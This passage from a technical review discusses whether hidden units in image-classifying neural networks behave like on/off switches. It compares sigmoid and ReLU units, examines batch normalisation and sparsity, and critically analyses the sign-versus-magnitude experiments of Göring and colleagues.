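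Lu and colleagues derived four rules from the clusters, equivalent to the formula that had created the groups. C4.5rules, a program that derives rules from decision trees, needed 18 rules for the same problem. On a harder problem, the network gave five rules and C4.5rules gave 20. One of the network's five rules was right for only 78.3% of the records it assigned to group A in a test set of 10,000. Lu and colleagues attributed this to errors in the pruned network, which the rules reproduced.

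Setiono and Liu (1995), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, likewise report that extracted rules preserved the high accuracy of the original networks. A unit with many inputs can produce unwieldy rules even if it takes only a few values. Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, dealt with this by training a small new network to predict which of its values the unit takes, and repeating this until each unit had few inputs. *Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks* (2010) summarises an earlier method that divides each unit's range into intervals instead of clusters.

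Clustering suits small, pruned networks when the aim is to reproduce the network's decisions. The three units above have 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations of values, few enough to list and check by hand. A layer of 100 units with three values each would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations. The clusters can also depend on the order of the training examples, since the first value always starts a cluster.

### Testing whether the choice matters

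Experimenters can repeat an analysis with several thresholds, such as 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. If the accuracy of a classifier based on the bits hardly changes over this range, the conclusion doesn't depend on choosing 0.5. If accuracy peaks sharply at one threshold, that value needs a justification. Experimenters who pick the best-scoring threshold should use training or validation images, because choosing it on the test images would inflate the measured accuracy.

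Moving the threshold changes only the bits whose activation values lie between the old and new settings, so it also helps to count those values. If 2% of a layer's activation values lie between 0.4 and 0.6, spread independently over its units, moving the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 changes 2% of the bits. In a layer of 100 units, this changes at least one bit in about 87% of the patterns (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A count of distinct patterns, or a perplexity, may therefore be much more sensitive to the threshold than a classifier that combines evidence from all the units.

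The check that Lu and colleagues built into their method can be used with any of these rules. It replaces each activation with the typical value for its state, runs the rest of the network and compares the outputs with the original ones. This tests whether the states preserve what the later layers use, which a separate classifier's accuracy can't show.

The median rule guarantees that a unit with varied outputs isn't dead and is off for about half the images. Counts of dead units and of how often units are off therefore depend on the threshold as much as on the network.

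## Do sigmoid units also come to act as switches?

The on/off states of trained sigmoid units, defined by a threshold of 0.5, can classify images almost as well as the full network. Davel and colleagues found this in a network with seven hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units, trained on Fashion-MNIST. They had expected discrete behaviour from ReLU units, whose formula contains a gate, but were somewhat surprised to see it in sigmoid units.

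They used the same two layer classifiers as for ReLU, a discrete one based on the units' on/off states and a continuous one based on their pre-activations. Both behaved much as they had in ReLU networks, except that the continuous classifier was slightly more accurate than the discrete one in the deeper layers of the sigmoid network.

The continuous version is a fairer test for sigmoid units than for ReLU units. With ReLU units, it can use differences that the next layer never receives. A sigmoid unit gives a different output for every z, so its activation value a determines z = ln(a/(1 − a)). The classifier and the next layer therefore have the same information, although a saturated unit represents it with very small differences in a.

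Davel and colleagues trained their ReLU networks with squared error and their sigmoid network with cross-entropy, so differences between the two kinds of network may be partly due to the loss function. Pretorius used cross-entropy for both kinds and tuned the learning rate separately for each network, which makes differences easier to attribute to the activation function.

### Accuracy from layer to layer

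Pretorius applied the classifiers to sigmoid networks with two, four, six and eight hidden layers of 200 units each. On Fashion-MNIST, the discrete version was more accurate in the first layer. In deeper layers, the accuracies of the two versions converged and reached that of the network itself. The two-layer network was too shallow for this, and its layer classifiers remained less accurate than the network.

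On MNIST, the classifiers caught up with the network at an earlier layer. The discrete version's test accuracy then dipped slightly, most visibly in the four-layer network, though its training accuracy didn't. Pretorius suggests that overfitting may be the cause, with deep units grouping the training images in ways that suit new images less well. ReLU networks had a similar but smaller dip.

Since z determines the bit, the discrete version's early lead probably reflects how the classifiers estimate and combine probabilities. The lead also depends on width. In sigmoid networks with 100 units per layer, the discrete version was slightly behind the continuous one.

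To see when this behaviour develops, Pretorius followed a sigmoid network and a ReLU network during training on Fashion-MNIST, each with six layers of 100 units. They ended with almost the same test accuracy, 89.6% for sigmoid and 89.24% for ReLU. In the sigmoid network, the continuous version improved steadily from layer to layer at every stage of training. The discrete version at first did well in one layer and worse in the next, and became stable only around the tenth epoch. After the thirtieth epoch it did worse in the last hidden layer than in the layers before, but this drop was gone in the final network.

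The on/off states of sigmoid units also become informative, but less steadily than those of ReLU units. Accuracy improves mostly in the later layers and changes little in the first layer over the epochs examined.

### Do the outputs move towards 0 and 1?

A bit can be informative even if the unit never saturates, so the accuracy of the discrete classifier can't show whether sigmoid outputs come close to two values. Pretorius therefore plotted the median output of each unit for each digit in an MNIST network with four layers of 200 units, giving 8,000 medians in all.

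Before training, the medians in the first layer cluster around 0.5. After training, many medians move towards 0 or 1, especially in the third and fourth layers, while more units in earlier layers stay closer to the middle. In the last hidden layer, some units give almost the same output for every image of a digit. Outputs in the second layer appear less saturated and more spread out, so the change isn't perfectly steady with depth. Pretorius noticed the same second-layer pattern in all the deeper networks.

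A median near 1 shows only that a unit's output is near 1 for at least half of the images. If a unit outputs 0.99 for 60% of the 3s and 0.02 for the rest, its median for 3s is 0.99, even though it is off for 40% of them. Pretorius therefore also calculated each unit's activity for each digit, which is the share of that digit's images for which the unit is on. In the third and fourth layers, most shares were close to 0% or 100%, with fewer in between than in the earlier layers. This pattern was even stronger in an eight-layer network.

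Sigmoid and ReLU networks looked surprisingly similar in that a deep unit in either tends to be in the same state for nearly all images of a digit. This result describes each unit separately. Davel and colleagues repeated the layer classifiers for the sigmoid network but report no pattern counts for it, so it remains unclear whether the images of a class come to share one activation pattern, as they do in deep ReLU layers.

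### Untrained networks are polarised too

Units can be polarised, with activity close to 0% or 100%, even in a network that has learned nothing. In Pretorius's untrained sigmoid network, each of the deeper units is either on for every image or off for every image, so its bit contains no information about the class.

A rough calculation shows how random weights can produce this. Pretorius set the starting weights of the sigmoid networks by Xavier initialisation, a standard scheme that gives weights between two layers of 200 units a standard deviation of about 0.07. Suppose each first-layer output is near 0.5 and varies by about 0.1 from image to image. The pre-activation of a second-layer unit then has two parts:

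- a fixed offset of half the sum of its weights, typically about 0.5 × 0.07 × √200 ≈ 0.5 in size
- a part that differs between images, typically by about 0.1 × 0.07 × √200 ≈ 0.1

The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so the second-layer outputs vary by only about 0.025. By the fourth layer, the pre-activations vary by about 0.006, while the offset is still around 0.5. Nearly every unit therefore stays on one side of its threshold for all images.

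These units aren't saturated. A unit with an offset of 0.5 outputs about 0.62 for every image, which counts as on but is far from 1. The medians are consistent with this, since in the untrained network they are only slightly further from 0.5 in the second layer than in the first. In the last hidden layer, the output distributions for the ten digits overlap almost exactly.

Training therefore makes deep units respond differently to different digits. It also moves their outputs closer to 0 and 1, although the units were polarised from the start. The activity shares alone would not separate these two changes.

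In untrained ReLU networks, by contrast, the activity shares in the deep layers have no clear structure, and the digits' distributions overlap less. One likely reason is that a ReLU unit has a slope of 1 when it is on, so differences between images don't shrink to a quarter or less at each layer.

### Units that are on for several classes

A deep ReLU unit often comes to specialise in one or a few classes. Deep sigmoid units are less specialised, and Pretorius found that many of them switch on for most images of several digits.

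Such a unit can still be a good switch. A unit that is on for exactly one of ten equally common classes provides 0.47 bits of information about the class, while a unit that is on for exactly five provides a full bit. Four well-chosen units of the second type allow 16 patterns, enough to tell ten classes apart. Low specialisation makes a single unit harder to label but doesn't make a layer's pattern less informative.

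Pretorius is more concerned with how well a unit separates the classes for which it is on. Suppose a unit's pre-activation is 5 for images of the digit 3 and 7 for images of the digit 8. A ReLU unit passes on 5 and 7, so the next layer can easily use the difference. A sigmoid unit passes on 0.993 and 0.999, which are nearly the same. Pretorius considers the main advantage of ReLU to be that it can separate classes above the threshold as well as across it. On this reading, a saturated sigmoid unit is closer to a two-valued switch than an active ReLU unit is, which may be a handicap.

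Any disadvantage of sigmoid units was small on these tasks. The four-layer MNIST networks reached test accuracies of 98.18% with sigmoid and 98.6% with ReLU, a difference of about 42 images in 10,000. Pretorius argues that vanishing gradients can't fully explain the difference, since both kinds of network could fit the MNIST training images almost perfectly. Pretorius, Barnard and Davel (2019), in *ReLU and sigmoidal activation functions*, likewise conclude from two benchmark tasks that the most noticeable difference is how class information moves through a network. That paper came from the same project as the dissertation, so it isn't independent support.

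### How often the units are off

Sigmoid units are on more often than ReLU units. The table gives the average share of MNIST training images for which a unit is off, in networks with four layers of 200 units. The averages cover three training runs and leave out dead units. The last two columns are for networks with batch normalisation, a method that rescales pre-activations during training.

| Layer | ReLU (%) | Sigmoid (%) | ReLU, normalised (%) | Sigmoid, normalised (%) |
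|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 55.4 | 62.9 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 75.5 | 60.7 | 53.4 | 33.2 |
| 3 | 77.1 | 56.4 | 65.7 | 34.4 |
| 4 | 78.9 | 52.2 | 65.8 | 33.7 |

Without batch normalisation, ReLU units were off for 76–79% of the images and sigmoid units for 52–61%. In the last four layers of the eight-layer networks, ReLU units were off for 63–69% and sigmoid units for 42–56%.

People often call a layer sparse if most of its units are off, and some researchers have attributed the success of ReLU networks to sparsity. Pretorius doubts that sparsity is the main reason, because batch normalisation made the ReLU networks less sparse and slightly more accurate.

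For sigmoid units, sparsity is partly a matter of labelling. Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), a unit's contribution to the next layer through a weight v can be written in two ways:

vσ(z) = v − vσ(−z)

Reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, and adding v to the next unit's bias, therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. The unit is now on whenever it used to be off, so a sigmoid unit that was off for 40% of the images is now off for 60%. (Without batch normalisation, Pretorius's networks had biases only in the first layer, so this change would require adding biases to later layers.) The same change doesn't work for a ReLU unit, because it outputs exactly zero when it is off.

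The sparsity figures therefore describe how a trained sigmoid network happens to use its two states, not how switch-like its units are. A unit that is on for a random half of every digit's images and a unit that is on for exactly five digits are both off for 50% of the images, but only the second separates any classes. Swapping on and off also leaves polarisation unchanged, since 0% becomes 100% and vice versa. Polarisation by class is therefore the more useful measure here.

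Dead units present a similar problem. The next table gives their share in networks with 200 units per layer trained on MNIST.

| Hidden layers | ReLU (%) | Sigmoid (%) | ReLU, normalised (%) | Sigmoid, normalised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.38 | 1.5 | 2.38 | 2.87 |
| 8 | 20.12 | 10.5 | 3.93 | 8.81 |

The eight-layer ReLU network had about 322 dead units among its 1,600, nearly twice as many as the sigmoid network. But a count of dead units includes only those whose bit is always 0. For sigmoid units, a bit that is always 1 is just as uninformative, and reversing the signs turns one into the other. The number of sigmoid units with constant bits may therefore be higher than the count of dead units.

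Pretorius also describes a sudden fall in activity in the last layers of the eight-layer sigmoid network, based on a map of one network. The averages over three runs don't clearly support this. Units in the seventh layer were off for 41.8% of the images, less than in most other layers, and units in the eighth for 53.6%. The fall may be limited to the mapped network.

### What batch normalisation changes

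Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of a unit's pre-activations over a batch of images and divides by their standard deviation, which gives them a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then multiplies them by a learned scale and adds a learned shift.

Standardising a sigmoid's input makes it harder for the unit to saturate. If the standardised values follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them lie between −2 and 2, where the sigmoid's output is between 0.12 and 0.88. About 0.3% lie below −3 or above 3. The network would have to learn a large scale factor to push most outputs close to 0 or 1.

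The results from trained networks are consistent with this. With batch normalisation, the class medians in Pretorius's four-layer sigmoid network were further from 0 and 1 and overlapped less near those values. In the eight-layer network, fewer units had activity of 0% or 100%. ReLU networks also became less polarised, but they still changed clearly from general to class-specific units, starting around the fifth layer instead of the second or third. Few units in the sigmoid network became class-specific in this way.

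Davel and colleagues found a related effect when they varied how they trained their ReLU networks. Batch normalisation, noise in the training data and optimisers without adaptive step sizes generally increased the number of patterns per class and reduced saturation. They suggest that noise is the common factor.

Accuracy didn't depend on polarisation in any consistent way. On MNIST, batch normalisation raised the four-layer sigmoid network's test accuracy from 98.18% to 98.36% while making its units less switch-like. On Fashion-MNIST, the sigmoid networks generally did better without batch normalisation. Polarisation is a common result of ordinary training on digit classification, but a sigmoid network can evidently do the task well without strongly polarised units.

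### A harder image set

The pattern largely disappears on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs. Pretorius plotted the class medians of four-layer networks trained on these images, and for both sigmoid and ReLU networks the medians looked more like those of untrained networks. The sigmoid network still classified 52.5% of the test images correctly, slightly more than the ReLU network's 51.04% and far above chance.

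Pretorius attributes the weak separation to the difficulty of the task, which prevents the network from fitting the data well. The medians may also resemble those of an untrained network partly because the saved network had received little training. The dissertation saves each network at the epoch with the highest validation accuracy, and for almost all configurations on CIFAR-10 this came within the first few epochs, before overfitting set in.

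Medians from the end of training, at 300 epochs, would help separate the two explanations. The four-layer ReLU network eventually fitted all the CIFAR-10 training images, so its medians might look quite different by then. The deepest sigmoid networks with 200 units per layer struggled to fit even the training images, and for these networks Pretorius does consider vanishing gradients a likely cause.

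### Why the ReLU account of training does not carry over

Davel and colleagues explain the discrete behaviour of ReLU units by the fact that each unit learns only from the images that turn it on. For sigmoid units, the general formula for a weight update still holds, but none of the slopes in it is ever exactly zero. For the weight from unit k to unit j, with cross-entropy loss and softmax outputs, it becomes

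Δw = η · Σ over all inputs [ a_k · Σ over all paths (product of the slopes) × (product of the weights) × (target − output) ]

For sigmoid units, the sum covers all inputs and all paths, because no unit blocks anything completely. Every image trains every unit to some extent, and the slopes determine how much. Davel and colleagues call this a weighted membership rule, in contrast to the hard rule for ReLU.

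The sigmoid's slope equals σ(z)σ(−z), which falls off equally on both sides of the threshold, so the weights in this rule don't favour images for which the unit is on. An image at z = 0 has about 38 times the influence of one at z = 5 or z = −5, other things being equal.

In the earlier example of a single update, unit k had an activation of 0.5 and the errors reaching unit j added up to 1.1, so the weight between k and j changed by 0.55η if the ReLU unit j was on. If j is a sigmoid unit instead, the weight changes by 0.55η times the sigmoid's slope.

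| Pre-activation of unit j | Weight change, ReLU | Weight change, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0.025η |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.137η |
| 0.1 | 0.55η | 0.137η |
| 3 | 0.55η | 0.025η |

All else being equal, a ReLU unit learns as much from an image that barely turns it on as from one that turns it on strongly. A sigmoid unit learns mostly from images that put it near its threshold, on either side, and little from images that turn it firmly on or off. So if a sigmoid unit is firmly on for all 3s, the 3s have little further influence on its incoming weights. The idea that a unit refines its features on the images that activate it therefore fits ReLU units, but not a sigmoid unit that is firmly on.

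Whether a unit is on or off still matters, because the formula also contains a_k, the output of the unit in the previous layer. Unit k outputs 0.953 at z = 3 and 0.047 at z = −3. Other things being equal, the weight leaving it therefore changes about twenty times as much when the unit is on than when it is off. A sigmoid unit's state thus affects changes to its outgoing weights much as a ReLU unit's does, whereas changes to its incoming weights depend mainly on its distance from the threshold.

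This may also explain why polarisation tends to last once it has developed. As an image moves away from a unit's threshold, it has less effect on the weights that could bring it back. Other images near the threshold can still change those weights and so move the distant image.

A sigmoid unit does learn more like a ReLU unit when its pre-activations are negative for all images. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2019) observed such units in *Experimental study of the neuron-level mechanisms emerging from backpropagation*. Below the threshold, the sigmoid's slope rises with z, so the images with the highest pre-activations affect the unit's learning most. The slope at z = −1, for example, is about 30 times the slope at z = −5. Like a ReLU unit, such a unit can learn mainly from part of the data while other units learn from the rest. Under the 0.5 rule, however, it would count as dead.

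### What pushes the outputs apart

The slope alone doesn't drive outputs towards 0 or 1. If the error pushed an image's output up at one stage of training and down at another, the output could settle in the middle. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer measured whether this happens.

They trained networks with two layers of 512 units on MNIST, using ReLU, sigmoid or linear units. Every ten batches, they recorded the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs of randomly chosen units, for 30,000 images. The sign of the derivative shows whether a higher output (negative) or a lower one (positive) would reduce the loss for that image. Over the 50 epochs, this gave 2,350 recordings for each combination of unit and image.

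In the six units that Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer show, the sign stayed the same throughout training for most images. Each unit received a consistent signal to raise its output for about half of the images and to lower it for the rest. The pre-activations of these two groups moved apart during training but still overlapped at the end.

Outputs drift towards 0 and 1 because the error keeps pushing most of them in one direction. The sigmoid's flat ends only slow them down once they get there. The same separation occurred in the linear units, which have no threshold and never saturate, so the sorting of images into two groups seems to come from training a classifier by back-propagation, with the activation function affecting the form it takes.

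Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer call their evidence preliminary. They used one small network design on one image set, and their plots of the two groups separating show only one unit for each activation function. The groups are also based on the sign of the derivative, not on a threshold of 0.5, so a unit could partly separate the groups while being on for both.

### Evidence from other networks

No later study seems to have repeated the sigmoid experiments of Davel and colleagues or Pretorius. Their results come from one research group, which tested fully connected networks on small images. Other work supports some of their findings, particularly on saturation.

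Researchers observed early on that trained sigmoid units often output values near their extremes, as Baluja notes in *Empirical Explorations in Training Networks with Discrete Activations* (2018). *Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2013) reports widespread saturation in speech-recognition networks whose hidden units output values between 0 and 1. The units' slopes were typically far below the maximum of 0.25, and a large share of units were inactive. Small changes in the input therefore tended to shrink from layer to layer, making the deep features more stable.

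These units saturated even though most individual weights were small. In a network with six layers of about 2,000 units each, 98% of the weights after the first layer had magnitudes below 0.5. Small weights can still saturate a unit that has many inputs. For example, a thousand inputs of 1, with weights of 0.1 and random signs, typically produce a pre-activation with a magnitude of about 3, where a sigmoid unit is nearly saturated.

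All of these trained networks were classifiers, and the switch-like behaviour may depend on that. Baluja trained networks whose units could output only −1 or 1, using the sign of z in the forward pass and the slope of tanh in the backward pass. When classifying points on a checkerboard, a network with two layers of 100 such units was 98.4% accurate, compared with 97.8% for ordinary tanh units. With only 10 units per layer, accuracy was 71.1% for the two-valued network and 97.5% for the tanh network.

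The two-valued units did much worse at approximating a smooth, wavy surface. With two layers of 50 units, their error was 3.39, compared with 0.11 for tanh. With 64 output levels per unit instead of two, the error fell to 0.10. A classifier with enough units can work well without the intermediate values, but a network that has to produce finely graded outputs benefits from them. Sigmoid units trained on such a task might therefore stay further from 0 and 1.

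## Do signs matter more than magnitudes under other activation functions?

Göring and colleagues claim that image classifiers depend far more on the signs of their units' outputs than on the magnitudes, and that this holds for SiLU, GELU and tanh as well as ReLU. In their preprint, they test the claim on hundreds of trained networks. The evidence is strong for the last hidden layer but much weaker for the layers before it.

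### Splitting an output into sign and magnitude

An activation function is sign-preserving if its output has the same sign as z whenever z isn't 0. Göring and colleagues define the sign of a number as +1 if it is above zero and −1 otherwise, so zero counts as negative. This convention makes ReLU sign-preserving, because its output of 0 for a negative z has the sign −1. The output h of any such unit is the product of a sign and a magnitude:

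h = S · M, where S is +1 or −1 and M = |h|

| Activation function | Output at z = −1 | Output at z = 1 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| GELU | −0.159 | 0.841 | 0.34 |
| SiLU | −0.269 | 0.731 | 0.23 |
| tanh | −0.762 | 0.762 | 0 |

The sign code is the list of S for all hidden units. For a ReLU network, it is the activation pattern with −1 in place of 0.

Networks with the same weights have the same signs in the first hidden layer whichever sign-preserving activation function they use. Signs can differ in later layers, which receive magnitudes as well as signs, although Göring and colleagues state that the networks' sign codes are the same. In the earlier example, a unit with z = 2 feeds a second unit through a weight of 1 and a bias of −1. If both are ReLU units, the second has a pre-activation of 2 − 1 = 1 and is on. If both are tanh units, its pre-activation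 is 0.964 − 1 = −0.036, which is negative.

### Reading the class from the last layer

In the first experiment, a K-nearest-neighbours classifier uses only the signs in the last hidden layer. It classifies each new image based on the 15 training images whose signs match the new image's in the most places. Earlier work by He and colleagues classified images from ReLU codes in a similar way, and the new experiment extends the test to smooth activation functions.

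Göring and colleagues trained 540 networks, one for each combination of three designs, four activation functions, three image sets, five amounts of training data and three random starts. The designs were a fully connected network with six layers of 1,024 units, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The image sets were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The sign classifier's accuracy stayed close to the network's own throughout, with no consistent difference between activation functions.

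In the transformer results, the signs come from running totals to which each block adds its output. These totals do not pass through an activation function, so the results are not strictly about hidden units.

How much accuracy the signs preserve depends on the network's size. In a further 353 SiLU networks of varying depth and width, all trained on CIFAR-10, classifying by signs alone lost a substantial part of the accuracy when the network was shallow or narrow. The gap fell below three percentage points only when a network was both deep and wide enough, and even then width did not always help. The next table shows three fully connected SiLU networks trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits, with the sign classifier using ten neighbours.

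| Units per layer | Hidden layers | Network accuracy (%) | Sign classifier accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8 | 81.7 | 80.9 |
| 1,024 | 8 | 82.6 | 78.0 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 83.0 | 82.6 |

The second network is four times as wide as the first, yet its gap is 4.6 points instead of 0.8.

A small gap means that the two classifiers make about the same number of errors, but not necessarily on the same images. If each is wrong on 20% of the images, they could still disagree on as many as 40%.

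The signs might also do well merely because of neural collapse, in which the last layer's outputs cluster tightly around one average per class. This happens in some networks that train for a long time, and any crude summary of the outputs would then separate the classes. Göring and colleagues checked for it on SVHN by assigning each image to the class with the nearest average output. This rule was right for at most 60–70% of the test images, compared with about 80% for the networks, so the outputs had not collapsed.

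### Flipping signs and randomising magnitudes

An outside classifier shows only that the signs contain information about the class, so Göring and colleagues also altered signs and magnitudes inside the network. In both interventions, they chose units at random, with the same probability in every hidden layer.

In the first, they reverse the sign of each chosen unit's output and keep its magnitude. The altered outputs then pass through the rest of the network, where they can change the signs and magnitudes of later units' outputs.

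In the second, they run the unmodified network on the image and store every sign. They then run it again, replacing the magnitude of each chosen unit with the absolute value of a random draw from a standard normal distribution. At each later layer, they impose the stored signs so only magnitudes can change.

The experiments tested both interventions on fully connected networks trained on SVHN and ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, using all four activation functions. Flipping 20% of the signs reduced accuracy to about 10%, which is chance level, in all eight cases. When every magnitude was randomized but every sign was kept, the ResNets' accuracy stayed at 93–95%, while the accuracy of the fully connected networks varied much more.

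| Activation function | Accuracy lost with every magnitude random (points) |
|---|---|
| ReLU | about 36 |
| GELU | about 34 |
| SiLU | about 32 |
| tanh | about 2 |

Göring and colleagues explain this order by the part of each function that is the same for z and −z. The sign of z gives no information about this part. The averages in the first table are its values at z = 1. These averages put the functions in the right order but don't predict the size of the losses. For example, the average for SiLU is less than half that for ReLU, but SiLU lost nearly as much accuracy.

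### Which layers the random magnitudes test

When every magnitude is random, the fully connected network's score for class c is

score = Σ w_cj · S_j · |η_j| + b_c

where j runs over the last hidden layer, w_cj is the weight from unit j to class c, b_c is a bias and η_j is a random draw. The image affects this score only through the stored signs S_j. Random magnitudes in earlier layers have no effect, because the experiment overwrites both factors of each last-layer output. Randomising the last layer alone would give the same accuracy, apart from chance variation.

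The stored signs come from a normal run, with all earlier magnitudes intact. Nothing in the appendices suggests a different interpretation of the test. Göring and colleagues applied the interventions to all hidden layers, and their fully connected networks have nothing between the last hidden layer and the output weights that could carry other information.

(If only some units are randomised, the rest of the last layer keeps magnitudes computed from the altered earlier layers, so earlier damage can reach the output. The argument is exact only for the headline case.)

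The same reasoning applies to the ResNets if the replacement includes the last block's outputs, as the description implies. Skip connections can't protect an output that the experiment overwrites, although Göring and colleagues attribute the ResNets' robustness to these connections, which they say preserve the signs.

A more likely explanation is the averaging step before the final classifier. In a ResNet-18 of this kind, each filter in the last layer has outputs at 16 positions in the image, and the classifier receives their average. If each position gets its own random magnitude, averaging reduces the random variation to a quarter. The average also depends on how many positions are positive, so the classifier receives graded values even though each position contributes only a sign. The random magnitudes have a mean of about 0.8, so a filter that is positive at 12 of the 16 positions averages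 about 0.4, while one that is positive at only 4 averages about −0.4.

Unlike a nearest-neighbour classifier, the experiment shows that the network's own output weights, which were trained on ordinary magnitudes, can classify images from the signs of the last layer. They do this almost perfectly in ResNets and tanh networks and less well in the others.

Göring and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that earlier layers could do without their magnitudes. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the network could recover its signs after losing its magnitudes. Wu and colleagues came closer to such a test. They made every layer of a trained ReLU network binary without restoring any signs, which left it with 18.15% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

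The sign flips, by contrast, build up from layer to layer. If 20% of a layer's signs flip at random, the flipped 20% cancel part of the unflipped 80%, and the layer's average contribution to the next falls to 0.8 − 0.2 = 60% of its normal value. If this happened in each of six layers and the effects multiplied, about 5% would remain. This calculation ignores the activation functions, but it shows how flips in every layer could ruin the network's output even if flips in a single layer do no harm.

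Göring and colleagues describe the two interventions as deliberately asymmetric. The asymmetry makes sense for isolating magnitudes, but it means the two accuracies can't be compared directly. A fairer test would be to flip signs only in the last layer and compare the result with that of random magnitudes in the same layer.

### What happens to a unit that is off

The two interventions also have unexpected effects on an off ReLU unit, which has a sign of −1 and a magnitude of 0. Reversing the sign leaves the unit's value at 0, while replacing the magnitude makes it a negative random number. Göring and colleagues don't list these values, but they follow from the paper's definitions.

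| Unit | Normal output | After a sign flip | Average with a random magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, z = −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.80 |
| ReLU, z = 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.80 |
| SiLU, z = −1 | −0.269 | 0.269 | −0.80 |
| SiLU, z = 1 | 0.731 | −0.731 | 0.80 |
| tanh, z = −1 | −0.762 | 0.762 | −0.80 |
| tanh, z = 1 | 0.762 | −0.762 | 0.80 |

A sign flip therefore never switches a ReLU unit on or off. It leaves an off unit's output at zero and gives an on unit a negative output, which no ReLU unit can produce. In a layer where 75% of the units are off, flipping 20% of the signs changes only about 5% of the outputs. The collapse to chance shows how sensitive ReLU networks are to these impossible values, not how sensitive they are to units switching on or off.

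Random magnitudes have the opposite problem. They make every inactive ReLU unit send a sizeable negative signal, so the 36-point loss doesn't come only from losing the magnitudes of active units. Keeping inactive units at 0 and randomising only the active ones would be a cleaner test. SiLU and GELU units also receive values outside their normal range, since SiLU never falls below about −0.28 and GELU never falls below about −0.17. The replacements are similar to ordinary outputs on both sides of zero only for tanh, which may be why the tanh network lost so little.

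### Pushing the signs of a class apart

A network could classify its training images by their sign codes even if every image had a different code, as in the early layers of ReLU networks. Göring and colleagues argue that a network generalises to new images only when images of the same class have similar codes. To test this, they trained networks with a penalty on that similarity.

The penalty replaces each unit's sign with σ(z/0.005), because the sign is a step function and has no useful slope. This sigmoid is so steep that it already reaches 0.88 at z = 0.01. For each image, the values for all hidden units form a vector, which is scaled to length 1. The penalty is the squared dot product of two images' vectors, averaged over all same-class pairs in a batch. The squared dot product is close to zero when no unit is on for both images.

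The experiments used SVHN and fully connected networks with eight layers of 1,024 units. With SiLU, the penalised network classified 97% of its training images correctly but only about 40% of the test images, while an ordinary network of the same size classified about 83% of the test images correctly. On average, only 34% of the five training images with the sign codes closest to a given image's shared its class. ReLU and GELU networks also generalised much worse under the penalty, but tanh networks were less affected.

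Across ordinary networks of different sizes, test accuracy tended to be higher when close neighbours more often shared a class, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Göring and colleagues conclude that shared signs within a class are necessary for generalisation, though they concede that the penalty may also change related properties.

With ReLU, the penalty destroys the similarity of the full outputs along with that of the signs. Suppose one picture of a 3 turns on only the first two units of a layer and another turns on only the last two. Their outputs might be (5, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4, 1), which don't overlap whatever the magnitudes of the active units. The experiment is good evidence that same-class images need similar internal representations, but it doesn't show whether the signs or the magnitudes of those representations make new images classifiable.

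### When the signs decide the answer

Göring and colleagues also derive a condition under which the last layer's signs determine the network's answer. For each unit, they calculate its average magnitude over the images that give it a positive sign and its average over those that give it a negative sign. For a ReLU unit, the second average is 0. Replacing each magnitude in the last hidden layer with the average for its sign gives a sign-only score for every class. The difference from the true score is the residual:

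true score = sign-only score + residual

The equation is exact, and using the averages minimises the mean squared error, as it does for a sigmoid unit.

For example, suppose a network classifies inputs as A or B using two ReLU units, and its score for A is the first unit's output minus the second's. When on, the first unit averages 2 and the second averages 1. If we keep only the signs and replace each active unit's output with its average, the score for A is always 2 − 1 = 1 when both units are on.

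| Actual outputs | True preference for A | Residual | Network's answer | Sign-only answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.1 | 0.7 | −0.3 | A | A |
| 1.2 and 1.5 | −0.3 | −1.3 | B | A |

The answers can differ only if the residual is at least as large as the sign-only preference. For each image, Göring and colleagues therefore compare the network's chosen class with every rival. They divide the size of the sign-only preference by the typical size of the residual among images with the same signs and the same predicted class. Z is the smallest of these ratios. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the residual overturns the preference for any one rival is at most 1/Z². With C classes there are C − 1 rivals, so

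share of images with different answers ≤ (C − 1) × average of 1/Z²

With ten classes and Z = 10 for every image, the two answers differ on at most 9% of the images. With Z = 3 for every image, the bound is 100%, which is uninformative. A few uncertain images can also make the bound nearly useless. For example, if Z is 10 for 90% of the images and 1 for the rest, the bound is 98%.

The theory suggests why wide networks might rely on signs. If each of d units contributes a small average preference for the right class, the total preference grows in proportion to d. If the units' deviations from their average magnitudes are nearly independent, the residual grows only as √d, so Z grows as √d. Depth makes the units' average preferences more decisive. With one hidden layer, the typical Z stayed below 0.23 even with 4,096 units.

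The approximate median values of Z on CIFAR-10 only partly fit this account.

| Units per layer | SiLU, 6 layers | SiLU, 12 layers | tanh, 6 layers | tanh, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 256 | 5 | 9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1,024 | 7 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4,096 | 9 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

From 64 to 4,096 units, √d grows eightfold, but Z roughly doubles in the six-layer SiLU networks and grows even less in the twelve-layer ones. One reason may be that the deviations are not independent in wide networks. On SVHN, their average correlation was at most 0.1 in SiLU networks with up to 256 units per layer, but rose to as much as 0.6 in networks with 512 or more. Göring and colleagues attribute the rise to most units being effectively always on or always off, so fewer units vary.

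A SiLU unit has a much larger average magnitude when positive than when negative, and this asymmetry can strengthen the sign-only preference. In tanh networks the two averages are almost equal, and Z is far too small for the bound to be informative. ResNets also tend to have low values of Z, because skip connections carry magnitudes forward from many earlier layers and make the residual larger. Yet tanh networks and ResNets lost the least accuracy when their magnitudes were random. The condition on Z is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the signs to decide the answer.

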